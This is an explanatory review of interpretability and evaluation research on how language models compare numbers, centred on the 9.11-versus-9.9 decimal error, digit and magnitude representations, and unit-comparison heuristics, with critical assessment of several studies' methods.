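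The result is good evidence that these neurons contributed to the error, but weaker evidence that the model was treating the numbers as Bible verses. Another AI system wrote the topic labels based on text that activated each neuron. A neuron labeled "Bible verses" might respond to any two whole numbers separated by a punctuation mark, whether or not they refer to the Bible. Switching it off would then remove the same reading of the decimals that a child with the whole-number misconception has.

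With the suspect neurons turned off, Llama still failed on more than a fifth of the pairs, although it never failed on decimals with one place. Either the search missed some of the responsible neurons, or the errors also had another cause.

### Sandoval's repair

Sandoval asked Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a model trained to follow instructions, "Which is bigger: 9.8 or 9.11?" in three formats. Sandoval reports that the model answered wrongly every time when the question was between "Q:" and "A:", 95% of the time when it was written with the markers that separate the user's turn from the model's in a chat, and never when it was followed only by "Answer:".

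To find out why, Sandoval copied activity from the plain format into the question-and-answer format. Copying the whole output of a late layer produced gibberish. Copying only the attention output of layer 10 (of 32) corrected the answer to 9.8, and copying it in the opposite direction made the model answer wrongly in the plain format. Copying the attention output of neighbouring layers did not correct the error.

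Sandoval had already tested and rejected the idea that the words and symbols of the question-and-answer format caused the error by crowding out the numbers. They took up 75.6% of layer 10's attention output, against 59.4% in the plain format, but when Sandoval varied that share directly between 40% and 60%, the answer stayed wrong.

Layer 10 has 32 attention heads, numbered from 0 to 31. Sandoval claims that only the even-numbered ones compare numbers. According to the abstract, patching any eight of the 16 even heads repairs the answer completely, while patching seven or fewer, or any number of odd heads, has no effect.

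It would be very surprising if training had given Llama's even and odd attention heads different functions, because the numbers are only labels. The heads in a layer work in parallel, and the model adds their outputs. Swapping an even head with an odd one, along with their weights, would not change what the model computes. (Some weights serve four neighbouring heads, but each group contains two even and two odd heads.) There are about 600 million ways to choose 16 heads out of 32, and only one picks exactly the even ones. A quirk in the code that selected or patched the heads seems a more likely explanation.

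The paper also contradicts itself about how many heads the repair needs. The introduction says that it needs all 32 and that no smaller set achieves even partial success, but the abstract puts the minimum at eight. One figure's caption gives every even head a 100% success rate when used alone, while a table gives a single head 0%.

Sandoval tries to explain the eight-head minimum with five internal features, patterns of activity that a separate program extracts from the layer. All five must be active for a correct comparison, and each even head supplies two or three of them. But five features can't produce this threshold. If every set of eight heads succeeds, at most seven of the 16 heads can lack any given feature, since eight heads without it would fail. A set of seven would then fail only if it consisted of exactly the seven heads that lack one of the features, so at most five sets of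 seven could fail. Sandoval reports that all 11,440 sets of seven fail.

The number of runs is another problem. Sandoval says he tested every combination of even heads 50 times. There are 12,870 ways to choose eight heads from 16, so the sets of eight alone would have taken 643,500 runs. He reports four to five hours of total computing time, with the model handling one question at a time. Finishing those runs in five hours would take more than 35 runs per second, leaving no time for any other experiment.

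### A thousand repeats of one question

Sandoval's main result is 1,000 successful repairs out of 1,000, with a 95% confidence interval from 99.7% to 100%. That interval assumes independent trials, but Sandoval fixed the random seed and set the temperature, which controls how much chance enters the choice of each token, to 0. Every repeat should therefore give the same answer, so the 1,000 runs are effectively one trial.

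The settings also make some of the error rates hard to believe. If the chat format gives the same answer on every run, its error rate can be 0% or 100% but not 95%. Another table, also at temperature 0, compares several models on 10 runs each and includes error rates of 95%, 85%, 25% and 5%, although 10 runs can only give multiples of 10%.

It is also not always clear which format failed. According to the main text, the "Q:" and "A:" format produces the error, but according to an appendix, the same format is the one that reliably gives the correct answer.

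The patching has a weakness unrelated to sample size. Sandoval matched the formats position by position, up to the length of the shorter one, but the "Q:" at the start of one format shifts all its later words. The patch therefore takes information from one word's position and puts it in the position of a different word. If the patch changes the answer, it's hard to say what information caused the change.

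Sandoval's evidence for when the model commits to the right answer is weaker than it looks. He reads off what the model would be likely to say if it stopped at each layer, and finds that with the plain format, the model starts to favour the token "9" at layer 25. He takes this as the point where it commits to 9.8, but 9.11 also begins with 9, so the token doesn't show which answer the model would give.

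Sandoval also tried five pairs of decimals, which are more informative than the repeats:

| Pair | Whole-number rule | Plain format | Question-and-answer format | After the repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9.8 and 9.11 | Wrong | Right | Wrong | Right |
| 8.7 and 8.12 | Wrong | Right | Right | No error to repair |
| 7.85 and 7.9 | Wrong | Right | Right | No error to repair |
| 3.4 and 3.25 | Wrong | Right | Right | No error to repair |
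| 10.9 and 10.11 | Wrong | Unclear | Wrong | Still wrong |

Llama never got three of the five pairs wrong, and the repair fixed one of the other two. The paper counts this as success on four pairs out of five. A pupil with the whole-number misconception would have failed all five, but Llama failed only two, even in the format meant to bring out the error. This is consistent with the mixed performance that Transluce found.

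Sandoval suggests that the repair failed on 10.9 and 10.11 because the tokenizer handles two-digit numbers differently. That is unlikely for this model, because its tokenizer gives 9 and 10 one token each, as *Categorical Perception in Large Language Model Hidden States* (2026) confirms. The "10" in 10.11 therefore takes no more tokens than the "9" in 9.11.

The paper has had only one version, submitted on 26 August 2025, and no one appears to have published a replication. The address it gives for the stored activations still contains the placeholder "YOUR-USERNAME". *Researchers fix Llama-3.1-8B reasoning errors with 8 even attention heads*, a notice from Sandoval's university, NYU Tandon, misreports the result as a 60% improvement in accuracy. In the paper, 60% is the share of the attention pattern that had to be replaced for the repair to work.

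The study supports only modest conclusions. Llama-3.1-8B's answer probably depends on the words around the question, and attention in the middle of the network may be part of the reason. The claim about even and odd heads needs an independent test before anyone relies on it.

### A model that says yes

*Debugging Numeric Comparisons in LLMs*, a blog post based on about 15 hours of research, looks for the cause of the error in Gemma-2-2B-IT, a small Google model. The post used questions of the form "Is 9.11 > 9.8?" and allowed only the answers "Yes" and "No". There were 500 questions of each type, and the two decimals in each question had the same whole-number part.

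| Numbers compared | Accuracy when the answer is yes | Accuracy when the answer is no |
|---|---|---|
| Decimals of different length | 100% | 15% |
| Decimals of equal length | 100% | 5% |
| Whole numbers of different length | 99% | 71% |
| Whole numbers of equal length | 99% | 74% |

Gemma would probably say yes both when asked whether 9.11 is greater than 9.8 and when asked whether 9.8 is greater than 9.11. This is not the kind of decimal misconception found in children. Whole-number thinkers do well on decimals of equal length, but Gemma's overall accuracy on those was 50%, lower than its 58% on decimals of different length.

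The post argues that the model represents the right answer internally but loses it at the end. A few layers before the output, the internal signal for yes or no was right on 80% to 90% of the questions. In the last layer, its accuracy fell to near chance for decimals. Switching off 50 of that layer's 9,216 neurons made the answers considerably more accurate, and accuracy also improved on questions that the author had not used to choose the neurons.

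This seems a reasonable account of why Gemma answers "Yes" too often, but it may not mean that the model computes the right answer and then loses it. The signal may be only somewhat stronger for true statements than for false ones, with the last layer adding enough to push nearly all of them over the threshold for "Yes". Reducing that boost would then improve accuracy without changing how the model compares numbers. The ablation also helped with whole numbers, which suggests that the 50 neurons had little to do with decimals in particular.

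Tests for the 9.11 error should present the two numbers in both orders, because some models tend to choose by position. *LLMs Know More About Numbers than They Can Say* (2026) found that Llama-2-7B and Mistral-7B almost always chose the second of two numbers, whatever their values, when the prompt contained one worked example. Someone who asked these models only about "9.9 or 9.11" might see them choose 9.11 and conclude that they misunderstood decimals.

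The order of the numbers can't explain the error in general, however. Some models chose 9.11 even when it came first, as it did in Opper's poll and in the question that TechNode reported. Llama-3.1-8B correctly chose 8.7 over 8.12, although 8.12 came second.

### Why tokens can't be the whole cause

Researchers most often attribute the error to tokenization. *A Triadic Suffix Tokenization Scheme for Numerical Reasoning* (2026) says that the weakness behind the 9.11 error "stems largely from tokenization". The paper proposes keeping groups of three digits but labeling each group with its magnitude, on both sides of the decimal point.

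Such a label might make it easier for a model to work out what the token "11" is worth after a decimal point. But the tokens alone are not enough to cause the error. When researchers switched off the neurons in the Transluce experiment, about half of the errors went away, even though the tokens stayed the same. The model therefore still had enough information after tokenization to compare the numbers.

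Changes of wording support the same conclusion. Sandoval asked the same question about the same numbers in three formats, and at least two of the formats produced different answers, although the paper is muddled about which. ChatGPT and Kimi also corrected themselves when users clarified the question, but this is weaker evidence because the clarification followed a wrong answer and may have told the chatbots that they had made a mistake. Liang (2025) avoided this problem in *9.9 vs 9.11* by asking separate questions. Claude Sonnet 4 chose 9.9 when asked which was bigger, and 9.11 when asked which *version* was bigger.

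Tokenization alone also can't explain the results in Sandoval's table. Llama's tokenizer splits 8.12 in the same way as 9.11, with a two-digit token at the end, yet the model compared 8.7 and 8.12 correctly and got 9.9 and 9.11 wrong.

Tokenization may still be part of the cause. A model that receives "11" as one token may be more likely to compare it with 9 than a model that receives two separate 1s. Testing this would require two models with the same training but different tokenizers. Comparing existing models is a poor substitute. Ni attributes Claude Opus 4.6's success with long decimals to its tokenizer, but that model also differs from GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3 in nearly everything else.

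### Length, dates and distraction

A rule of always choosing the decimal with more digits would also score 0% on Transluce's 1,280 pairs and fail all five of Sandoval's, so both sets of results count against it as strongly as they count against the whole-number rule. Llama might still have a weaker tendency to prefer more digits. Neither set can distinguish this from a whole-number tendency, because neither includes pairs such as 9.4 and 9.03, where only the preference for more digits gives the wrong answer.

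The date explanation is easier to test, because dates have limits. No month has 85 days, so a model misled by dates should have no trouble with 7.85 and 7.9, and Llama had none. But 8.12 and 3.25 both work as American-style dates, and Llama got those pairs right as well. The two pairs it failed both contain a number ending in .11. Associations with 11 September might explain the trouble with 9.11, but they don't obviously explain 10.11, and two failures are too few to support a conclusion. Those associations also can't be the main reason for the errors in the larger test, because if Llama had trouble only with 9.11, it would have scored far above 55% on 1,280 comparisons.

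A less specific possibility is distraction. Llama may represent only fairly weakly which decimal is larger, and any strong but irrelevant activity may override it. Silencing the verse and date neurons would then help because they were strongly active, whatever they represented. A comment on *Introducing Transluce*, the laboratory's announcement on the forum LessWrong, gives this idea some support because it describes a similar fix for a task unrelated to decimals, verses or versions. The commenter asked Llama how many times the letter r appears in "berry", and the model answered zero. The commenter then corrected the answer by silencing unrelated neurons with Transluce's tool, and remarked that the fix resembled the one for 9.8 and 9.11.

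That is one anecdote, but it suggests a better control for the original experiment. The Transluce team compared its chosen neurons with random ones. Most random neurons are hardly active on any given question, so switching them off should change little whichever explanation is right. A better control would use neurons that are just as active on the question but have labels unrelated to ordering, such as food or music. If silencing those helped equally, the distraction account would be much stronger, and if it didn't, the verses and dates would look more important.

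### Version numbers and the whole-number misconception

Liang offers a more charitable explanation. Version 9.11 of a program comes after version 9.9, and section 9.11 of a book comes after section 9.9. Asking which is bigger is therefore ambiguous unless the question says what the numbers are, and a model that answers 9.11 may have correctly compared them as version or section numbers.

In Liang's tests in July 2025, all the models treated the plain question as mathematical and answered it correctly. Some then made mistakes when the question was about version numbers. When asked which version was bigger, Gemini 2.5 Pro answered 9.9 and gave an explanation based on decimals. Claude Sonnet 4 correctly answered 9.11 but, by Liang's account, also explained the numbers as decimals. The test was small and run by a company that sells evaluation software, but it suggests that developers had pushed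 their models towards the mathematical reading without making them much better at telling the readings apart.

A model's answers to "which is larger?" cannot show whether it reads decimals as version numbers or has the whole-number misconception, because both lead to the same answer for every pair. To compare two version numbers, one compares the parts before the point and, if these are equal, the parts after it, treating each as a whole number. A pupil with the whole-number misconception compares decimals the same way. Both methods put 9.11 above 9.9 and 4.10 above 4.9, and both correctly put 9.4 above 9.03.

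Ordering the numbers as versions and having the misconception differ in what the person or model takes the numbers to be, so a test has to change that. A model that orders 9.9 and 9.11 as versions only because the question is vague should get them right once the question calls them decimals or asks for their positions on a number line. A model with the misconception, which reads the digits after the point as whole numbers, should keep making the mistake. The test could also ask the model to subtract one number from the other. Subtracting versions has no clear meaning, but a model with the misconception might say that 9.11 is larger by 2, or by 0.2.

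The evidence so far suggests that different models had different problems. The corrections by ChatGPT and Kimi are consistent with the question being ambiguous. Qwen2.5-7B's answer is not, because it described the task as comparing decimal numbers and then compared 11 with 8. GPT-3.5 Turbo likewise referred to "standard decimal notation" before comparing 11 with 9. As far as their written reasons can be trusted, these two models made the same mistake as the children.

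## Digits and magnitudes when models compare whole numbers

A model that picks 9.11 over 9.9 because 11 is greater than 9 has compared 11 and 9 correctly, but it has wrongly treated the digits after the decimal point as whole numbers. It therefore matters how models compare whole numbers. A network might convert each numeral into a magnitude, an internal estimate of the number's size, and check which is greater. Or it might keep the digits separate and compare them place by place, as pupils do on paper. The two methods should fail on different problems. Rough magnitudes are hard to tell apart when numbers are close, so a model that relied on them would struggle with 499 and 501. A model that compared digits would go wrong when it misread one, which could happen as easily with 200 and 700 as with 701 and 702.

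### Magnitudes and digits in people

Psychologists have studied the same question in people since 1967, when Robert Moyer and Thomas Landauer asked adults which of two digits was larger. *Zero as a semantic boundary* reports that the adults answered faster and made fewer mistakes when the digits were further apart, which is called the distance effect. People also show a size effect, meaning that they find larger numbers harder to compare when the difference is the same. *The Symbol Grounding Problem Revisited* gives the example that 7 and 6 are harder to compare than 3 and 2. Both effects would follow if two numbers were harder to compare when their ratio was closer to 1, because 6/7 is closer to 1 than 2/3 is. Psychologists call this dependence on ratio the ratio effect.

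The usual explanation is a "mental number line", which *The Neural Signatures of Processing Semantic End Values in Automatic Number Comparisons* describes as a metaphor for magnitudes on a compressed scale. If the scale is logarithmic, the distance between 6 and 7 is log 7 − log 6 = log(7/6), so it depends only on their ratio. Each number's position is slightly blurred, so people confuse neighbours more easily than distant numbers.

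However, a number line can't fully explain how people compare numbers. *Attention allows the SNARC effect to operate on multiple number lines* reports that Nuerk, Weger and Willmes compared pairs like 42 and 57 with pairs like 47 and 62. Both pairs differ by 15, but people are faster and more accurate on 42 and 57. In that pair, the larger number has both the larger tens digit and the larger units digit, whereas 62 has a larger tens digit than 47 but a smaller units digit. This unit-decade compatibility effect shows that people process the digits separately even when the tens digits alone determine the answer.

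People may well process whole magnitudes and single digits in parallel, as in the hybrid model that *Sex Differences in Number Magnitude Processing Strategies Are Mediated by Spatial Navigation* describes. The balance between the two also shifts with the task. According to *Cognitive control in number processing*, the compatibility effect grows when an experiment includes more pairs like 53 and 58, where only the units differ.

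### One wrong digit

Levy and Geva (2024), in *Language Models Encode Numbers Using Digit Representations in Base 10*, tested Llama 3 8B, a small model from Meta, on 5,000 sums of seven numbers with totals below 1,000. Most of the wrong totals were off by an exact multiple of 10 or 100. For sums of four to eight numbers, about 80% of the errors affected a single digit of the answer, often not the last. In their example, 132 + 238 + 324 + 139 makes 833, and a model is more likely to answer 633 or 823 than 831 or 834.

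Each of these totals is a single token for Llama, so the model produced the whole total at once rather than writing two digits correctly and then getting the third wrong. The total it produced looked like the correct one.

Levy and Geva also had the model compare all pairs of numbers below 1,000 that differ in exactly one digit:

| Digit that differs | Example | Gap between the numbers | Wrong answers |
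|---|---|---|---|
| Units | 121 and 127 | 1 to 9 | 6% |
| Tens | 121 and 171 | 10 to 90 | 3% |
| Hundreds | 121 and 721 | 100 to 900 | 8% |

They describe the errors as spread about equally over the three places. But each row has more than 4,400 pairs, so the difference between 3% and 8% is probably real. It is the opposite of the distance effect, because the model did worst on the numbers that were furthest apart. A person who relied on a number line would find 121 and 721 the easiest of the three examples.

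To see how models store numbers, Levy and Geva trained probes on 1,800 of the numbers up to 2,000 and tested them on the other 200. Each probe predicted one digit as a position on a circle, with the digit t at 36t degrees, so 9 is next to 0. The probes recovered every digit of a number 91% of the time in Llama 3 8B and 92% of the time in Mistral 7B, which has a separate token for each digit. Llama's tokens don't show which digits they contain, so the model must have learned this from the surrounding text.

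A probe for the whole value was right less than 1% of the time, but this is weaker evidence against magnitudes than it seems. The probe had to fit 2,000 numbers on one circle, 0.18 degrees apart, and an answer that was off by one counted as wrong, so it would fail even if the model had a rough sense of magnitude. The results for other number bases are stronger evidence. Digits in base 11 are 33 degrees apart, almost as far as in base 10, yet probes for bases other than 10 mostly scored 20% or less, so the model encodes numbers specifically in base 10.

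Levy and Geva also tested whether the model uses this code by changing it. They gave Llama prompts such as "375 + 0 =" and, in an early layer, moved one digit to the opposite side of its circle, which should change that digit by 5. Moving the tens digit of 375, for example, should produce 325. The model gave the exact intended number only 10% to 15% of the time, depending on the digit, but about half of its outputs were close. Swapping in a random number would have succeeded 0.1% of the time. The digit code therefore affects the answer, but the model probably also uses other information about the number, a possibility that Levy and Geva accept. *Modular Arithmetic* (2025) adds evidence that models process digits separately, with different components handling different digit places in simple sums.

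Storing numbers as digits makes a network less sensitive to small errors. If it stored 120 as a magnitude, an error of 1% would turn it into 121. The same error in a digit code would be too small to change any digit.

### Numbers that look alike

A numeral is also a string of characters. For example, 911 may be a quantity or a phone number. In *What is a Number, That a Large Language Model May Know It?*, Marjieh, Veselovsky and colleagues (2025) asked six models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, to rate the similarity of every pair of numbers from 0 to 999 on a scale from 0 to 1. They tested how well two measures of distance predicted the ratings.

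Edit distance is the smallest number of characters to insert, delete or replace to turn one string into another. It is 1 between 785 and 685, and 2 between 785 and 791. The numerical distance between x and y was 1 − exp(−|log x − log y|), leaving aside a tiny constant that makes the formula work for zero. This simplifies to 1 minus the smaller number divided by the larger, so it depends only on the ratio of the two numbers, like the human ratio effect. By this measure, 785 is much closer to 791 (0.008) than to 685 (0.127).

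The researchers converted both distances into similarities and fitted the ratings with a linear regression: rating = α + β × (string similarity) + γ × (numerical similarity). The table gives the share of the variation in the ratings that each version of the regression explained, averaged over the language models. The prompt used programming notation to label the numbers as whole numbers, int(), in one of the three conditions and as text, str(), in another.

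| Prompt | Both distances | Numerical distance alone | Edit distance alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| No label | 73% | 61% | 21% |
| int() | 72% | 65% | 16% |
| str() | 62% | 41% | 31% |

The two distances overlap, because numbers that share a hundreds digit are also fairly close in value. Edit distance adds 12 percentage points with no label, 8 with int() and 21 with str() (the first column minus the second). The int() label, which marks the inputs as whole numbers, made the ratings less string-like but not purely numerical.

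Similarity ratings can't be checked for correctness, so Marjieh and colleagues wrote a problem with a right answer. In one example, the model must choose which of two test tubes, at 685 and 791 parts per million, is closer to a target concentration of 785. GPT-4o chose the wrong tube, whose number looks more like the target (685 in this example), in only 0.02% of problems with three-digit numbers and 0.41% of those with five-digit numbers. Llama-3.1-70B did so in 11% and 19%, and Llama-3.1-8B in 37% and 47%.

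Marjieh and colleagues count these errors as string bias, but a model that guessed would also be wrong half the time, and one that judged only by appearance would be wrong every time. Llama-3.1-8B's 47% looks more like guessing. A control would be a problem in which the same tube is closer to the target both numerically and as a string, such as a choice between 784 and 652 for a target of 785. If the model still failed often, the appearance of the numbers would not be the main cause of its errors.

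The similarity ratings also did not predict which models would make errors. Edit distance alone explained 36% of the variation in GPT-4o's ratings and only 11% in Llama-3.1-70B's, yet GPT-4o made almost no errors with the test tubes. A model can evidently treat numbers as strings when it rates their similarity and still compare them correctly as quantities.

### Evidence for magnitudes

Other researchers have found something more like a number line inside models. According to *The Representational Geometry of Number* (Hu, Niu and Varma, 2026), Shah and colleagues reported in 2023 that distance, size and ratio effects appear in the vectors that models assign to numbers before processing any surrounding text. Hu and colleagues took the vectors for 1 to 9 in sentences such as "I have a total of 3 apples" from four models, including GPT-2 and Qwen2.5-Math. The vectors for close numbers pointed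 in more similar directions than those for distant ones, and the ratio of two numbers also predicted the similarity of their vectors well. The size effect was less consistent in Qwen2.5-Math.

These effects concern how the vectors are arranged, not speed or mistakes. Hu and colleagues used similarity between vectors as a stand-in for human response times, assuming that similar vectors are harder to tell apart. They did not check whether the models did worse on close numbers.

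In *Weber's Law in Transformer Magnitude Representations*, Cacioli (2026) tested versions of Llama, Mistral and Qwen on 26 numbers from 1 to 1,000. In every layer included in the main analysis, the distances between the numbers' vectors matched logarithmic differences between the numbers better than plain numerical differences. In the two main models, logarithmic magnitude accounted for 55% to 63% of the variation in these distances, and the number of digits for 8% to 15%. *Number Representations in LLMs* (2025) had already reported a compressed scale of this kind.

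This finding may be compatible with Levy and Geva's, despite the apparent contradiction. Every number above 15 in Cacioli's set ended in zero, so the test could hardly have revealed a code for separate digits. Levy and Geva's whole-value probe was just as poorly suited to detecting rough magnitudes. A vector of several thousand numbers has room for both codes in separate directions. In Qwen2.5-Math, Hu and colleagues found that the direction distinguishing odd from even numbers was almost exactly at right angles to the direction for magnitude.

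*Categorical Perception in Large Language Model Hidden States* shows that the same vectors reflect both a number's magnitude and its written form. In six models, the vectors for numbers on opposite sides of 10 or 100, where the number of digits changes, were further apart than the numbers' logarithmic distance predicted. The extra gap appeared even in Llama, which uses one token each for 9 and 10, so the number of tokens can't be the only cause.

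Cacioli also tested whether the logarithmic arrangement affects answers. Llama compared quantities expressed in words, such as "three dozen" and "twenty-eight", and its accuracy rose from 75% when the quantities differed by 5% to 89% when one was three times the other. Shifting Llama's activity along the magnitude direction in layer 5 changed the probability of its answer by an average of 2.8 percentage points, four times as much as shifts in random directions. In layer 23, where the logarithmic pattern was strongest, the shift had hardly more effect than a random one, so the layer with the clearest pattern was not the one that most affected the answer, at least when measured by shifts along a single direction.

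### A distance effect without a number line

A model's single pass shows no delays, so researchers look for distance effects in accuracy or in confidence, the probability that the model assigns to the right answer. Shaki, Kraus and Wooldridge (2023), in *Cognitive Effects in Large Language Models*, found that GPT-3 was too certain about direct comparisons of numbers for any effect to show. When they made the task harder by first assigning the numbers to x and y and then asking whether x was less than y, GPT-3's confidence rose with the distance between the numbers. It also rose with the difference in size between animals, but not with the distance between letters of the alphabet. GPT-3 was more certain about the order of neighbouring months than of distant ones, perhaps because neighbouring months often appear together in text. If so, confidence may reflect patterns in the training data as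 much as any internal scale.

A more surprising distance effect appeared in a model trained without numerals. In *Learning to Learn a Language*, Carstens-Behrens and Fröhlich (2026) trained a network of 300 million parameters entirely on sequences from small, randomly generated programs. They then gave it examples, each with two three-digit numbers and a label showing which was larger, and had it label a new pair. After 8,192 examples, its accuracy was 0.97 when one number was half the other and 0.68 when the ratio was 14 to 15. They liken this difference to the effect that Moyer and Landauer found in people.

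A much simpler rule, comparing only the first digits and guessing when they are equal, would produce almost the same figures. If one three-digit number is half another, their first digits always differ, so the rule is always right. There are 59 pairs of three-digit numbers with a ratio of exactly 14 to 15, and their first digits differ in 22 of them. The rule gets those 22 right and, on average, half of the other 37, which makes 69%, compared with the network's 68%.

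The match may be a coincidence, since the study's pairs may not have been spread evenly over those 59. Anyone with the model could test the rule using the pairs 798 and 855, and 700 and 750, which both have a ratio of 14 to 15. A network that relied on magnitude should be equally accurate on both pairs, but one that compared only first digits should get the first pair right and do no better than chance on the second.

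Ordinary language models probably don't use such a crude rule for every comparison. *Language Models Compare Quantities Using Number-specific and Unit-specific Heuristics* tested whether first digits and digit counts could explain how models compared quantities with units. These features explained at most 19% of the variation on borderline pairs, while differences in the numbers' values and in their units explained 75%. However, the numbers in that study could have different lengths, which can make the first digit a poor guide, as when comparing 12.300 with 9.5.

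Even a model that uses magnitudes may not have a single scale for them. *Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Known Mechanism*, from the interpretability company Goodfire, examined how GPT-2 small completes "The war lasted from the year 1711 to 17" with a later year. It found that the answer depends on many internal features, some of which cover only a narrow range. One was active only when the last two digits of the starting year were between 06 and 14, and it favoured end years from just over 10 to about 30. Many such features could together produce correct comparisons without anything resembling a number line.

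Whether people use a mental number line is also unsettled. Krajcsi, Lengyel and Kojouharova (2016), in *The Source of the Symbolic Numerical Distance and Size Effects*, showed that a network of linked symbols describes the human distance and size effects as well as a number line does. On this account, people quickly see that 9 is larger than 1 because they link 9 strongly with "large" and 1 with "small". They take longer to compare 5 and 6, which have similar links. According to *Different sources of the numerical comparison size effect*, the size effect arises separately, because people encounter small numbers more often.

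Krajcsi and Kojouharova (2017), in *Symbolic Numerical Distance Effect Does Not Reflect the Difference between Numbers*, separated these explanations by using invented digits whose values did not match how strongly people associated them with "small" and "large". Response times followed the associations rather than the values, although the error rates were inconclusive. A language model could learn such associations from text.

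Testing for the compatibility effect would better show whether language models compare numbers as people do, but no one appears to have published such a test. Levy and Geva's pairs can't be used for it, because their numbers differ in only one digit and so the digits never conflict. A model that compared whole magnitudes should do about equally well on 42 and 57 and on 47 and 62, since both pairs differ by 15. If it did worse on 47 and 62 however the question was worded, the units digit would be interfering as it does in people.

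### When a probe does better than the answer

Models can also answer a comparison wrongly when their internal activity contains the right answer. *LLMs Know More About Numbers than They Can Say* tested seven small models on questions such as whether 5.7 × 10² or 580 is larger, with one worked example in the prompt. The researchers also trained a probe on each model's internal activity to identify the larger number, then trained the models themselves on the task.

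| Model | Model's answers | Probe | Model's answers after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 50% | 96% | 96% |
| Llama-2-7B | 51% | 98% | 94% |
| OLMo-2-7B | 53% | 94% | 88% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 55% | 95% | 96% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 58% | 96% | 87% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 64% | 97% | 84% |
| Qwen3-8B | 70% | 99% | 96% |

GPT-4.1, a larger model whose internals the researchers could not probe, answered 94% correctly.

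The large gap between the first two columns overstates the models' knowledge, because part of it reflects the probe's extra practice at the task. The probe learned from 8,000 problems with answers, while each model saw one example. After the models were trained on the same 8,000 problems, most of the gap disappeared, and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct did slightly better than its probe had.

Still, a linear probe can only find a comparison if the network's activity contains it. Other probes estimated the size of each number, but when two numbers were within about 15% of each other, those estimates were too noisy to show which was larger. The comparison probe did much better in four of the seven models, so those four must have used something more precise than the magnitudes that the probes recovered. Separate digits are an obvious candidate, but the researchers did not test this.

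Llama-2-7B and Mistral-7B tended to choose the second number, probably because the right answer was also second in the worked example. When the researchers swapped the two numbers in the example, Llama-2-7B switched to always choosing the first, so its errors came from copying a position rather than misjudging the numbers' size. Five examples with the right answer in alternating positions removed the bias in Llama-2-7B, Mistral-7B and OLMo-2-7B, but the small models were still close to guessing when the numbers differed by less than about 7%. This seems to be a real difficulty with close numbers. GPT-4.1 had it to a lesser degree, scoring roughly 75% to 85% on such pairs.

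In Cacioli's study, both Mistral and Llama compared plain digits almost perfectly with one prompt. But on plain questions like "Which is larger, 47 or 83?", Mistral always chose by position and scored exactly 50%. Cacioli concluded that Mistral could not reliably access magnitude for comparison. Since it succeeded with the other prompt, the errors must have come from how it handled that form of question.

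Errors like these are corrected differently from a child's misconception. A pupil who expects 4.10 to follow 4.9 needs to learn something about decimals, whereas Llama-2-7B's internal activity already contained a usable comparison of the two numbers, and the model stopped choosing by position after only a few more examples.

How early the network compares the numbers may also matter. Across the seven models, the accuracy of probes on the first three layers predicted how well the model answered, even though those probes were much less accurate than later ones. The researchers speculate that the best representations arrive too late for the model to use them. Cacioli's experiment fits this idea, since shifting the magnitude in layer 5 changed Llama's answers but shifting it in layer 23 had little effect. A probe on a late layer may therefore find the right comparison when too few layers remain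 to turn it into an answer.

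## Comparing 110 cm with 1.2 m: numerals, units and equivalent notations

110 cm is shorter than 1.2 m, although 110 is much larger than 1.2. A careful person would convert 110 cm to 1.1 m before comparing the lengths. Someone in a hurry might compare only the numerals or only the units. Each shortcut often works but fails on some pairs, like the rules that pupils use for decimals.

In *Language Models Compare Quantities Using Number-specific and Unit-specific Heuristics*, Sasaki, Kamoda and colleagues tested which method best describes how language models compare quantities. They used seven open models from the Qwen3 and Olmo 3 families, with 4 to 32 billion parameters. Five were base models, which only continue a text, and two had further training to follow instructions. The questions covered metric lengths and masses, imperial lengths, and mixtures of the two systems. The models had to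 answer without writing any steps. Every number had three decimal places, so a model that read the digits after the decimal point as a whole number would still have compared the numerals correctly.

### The quantity margin

To measure how close a comparison is, Sasaki and colleagues define the quantity margin. If the two numerals are r₁ and r₂, and the sizes of their units are s₁ and s₂, then

margin = (log r₁ − log r₂) + (log s₁ − log s₂),

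with logarithms to base 10. The first bracket is the numeral difference and the second is the unit difference. For 110 cm and 1.2 m, the numeral difference is 2.04 − 0.08 = 1.96. A centimetre is 0.01 metres, so the unit difference is −2 − 0 = −2. The margin is therefore about −0.04. It is negative because the second length is larger, and close to zero because the lengths are nearly equal. A margin of 0.2 in either direction means that one quantity is about 1.6 times the other, and a margin of 1 means that it is ten times the other.

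All seven models became less accurate as the two quantities got closer in size. In one breakdown, apparently for Qwen3-4B-Base, accuracy was 100% when one quantity was 10 to 100 times the other, 92% to 93% when the ratio was between about 3 and 10, 87% to 88% between 1.6 and 3, and 75% to 79% below 1.6. Comparisons that mixed metric and imperial units tended to be harder than those within one system.

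Qwen3-4B-Base chose the same quantity in 93.9% of pairs after the researchers swapped the order of the two quantities, so a preference for the first or second position can't explain most of the errors. Closeness in size alone is not a good explanation either, because lengths that differ threefold should be easy to compare once the units are converted correctly.

### Weighing two cues

Sasaki and colleagues propose that the models weigh the numeral and the unit separately. In the simplest version, each cue only indicates a side:

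preference for the left quantity = a × N + b × U.

Here N is 1 if the left numeral is larger and −1 if the right one is. U is 1 if the left unit is larger, −1 if the right one is, and 0 if they are equal. The weights a and b are positive.

With 3 m and 2 cm, the numeral and the unit both favour 3 m. Whenever these two cues agree, the answer must be right, because a larger number of larger units is always more. With 110 cm and 1.2 m, the cues conflict. If the unit has more weight, the model correctly chooses 1.2 m over 110 cm but wrongly chooses it over 130 cm. If the numeral has more weight, the model chooses the length in centimetres both times, which is right for 130 cm and wrong for 110 cm. Either way, a model that followed this formula would fail exactly one of the two pairs, so its answer to one would predict its answer to the other.

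To test the idea, the researchers fitted regressions to the models' preferences, meaning the difference between the average log-probabilities per token of the two possible answers. They then measured how much of the variation in preference each regression explained on new pairs. These are the results for Qwen3-4B-Base on metric lengths, where "close pairs" are those with a margin between −0.2 and 0.2:

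| Information in the regression | All pairs | Close pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Quantity margin | 69% | 2% |
| Each quantity's size in a common unit | 69% | 4% |
| Exact numeral and unit differences | 71% | 6% |
| Only the signs of those differences (N and U) | 82% | 76% |

The contrast between 2% and 76% is weaker evidence than it looks that the model neglects the true sizes. The exact differences explain only 6%, even though they contain all the information in the signs, because the regressions in the table fit straight lines. A straight line fitted to margins of all sizes has to predict almost no preference when the margin is nearly zero, even for a model that firmly chooses the right answer. In a fairer comparison using small neural networks, which can fit curves, Sasaki and colleagues found that the margin explained 36% of the variation on close pairs and the numeral and unit differences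 explained 74%, which still favours separate cues.

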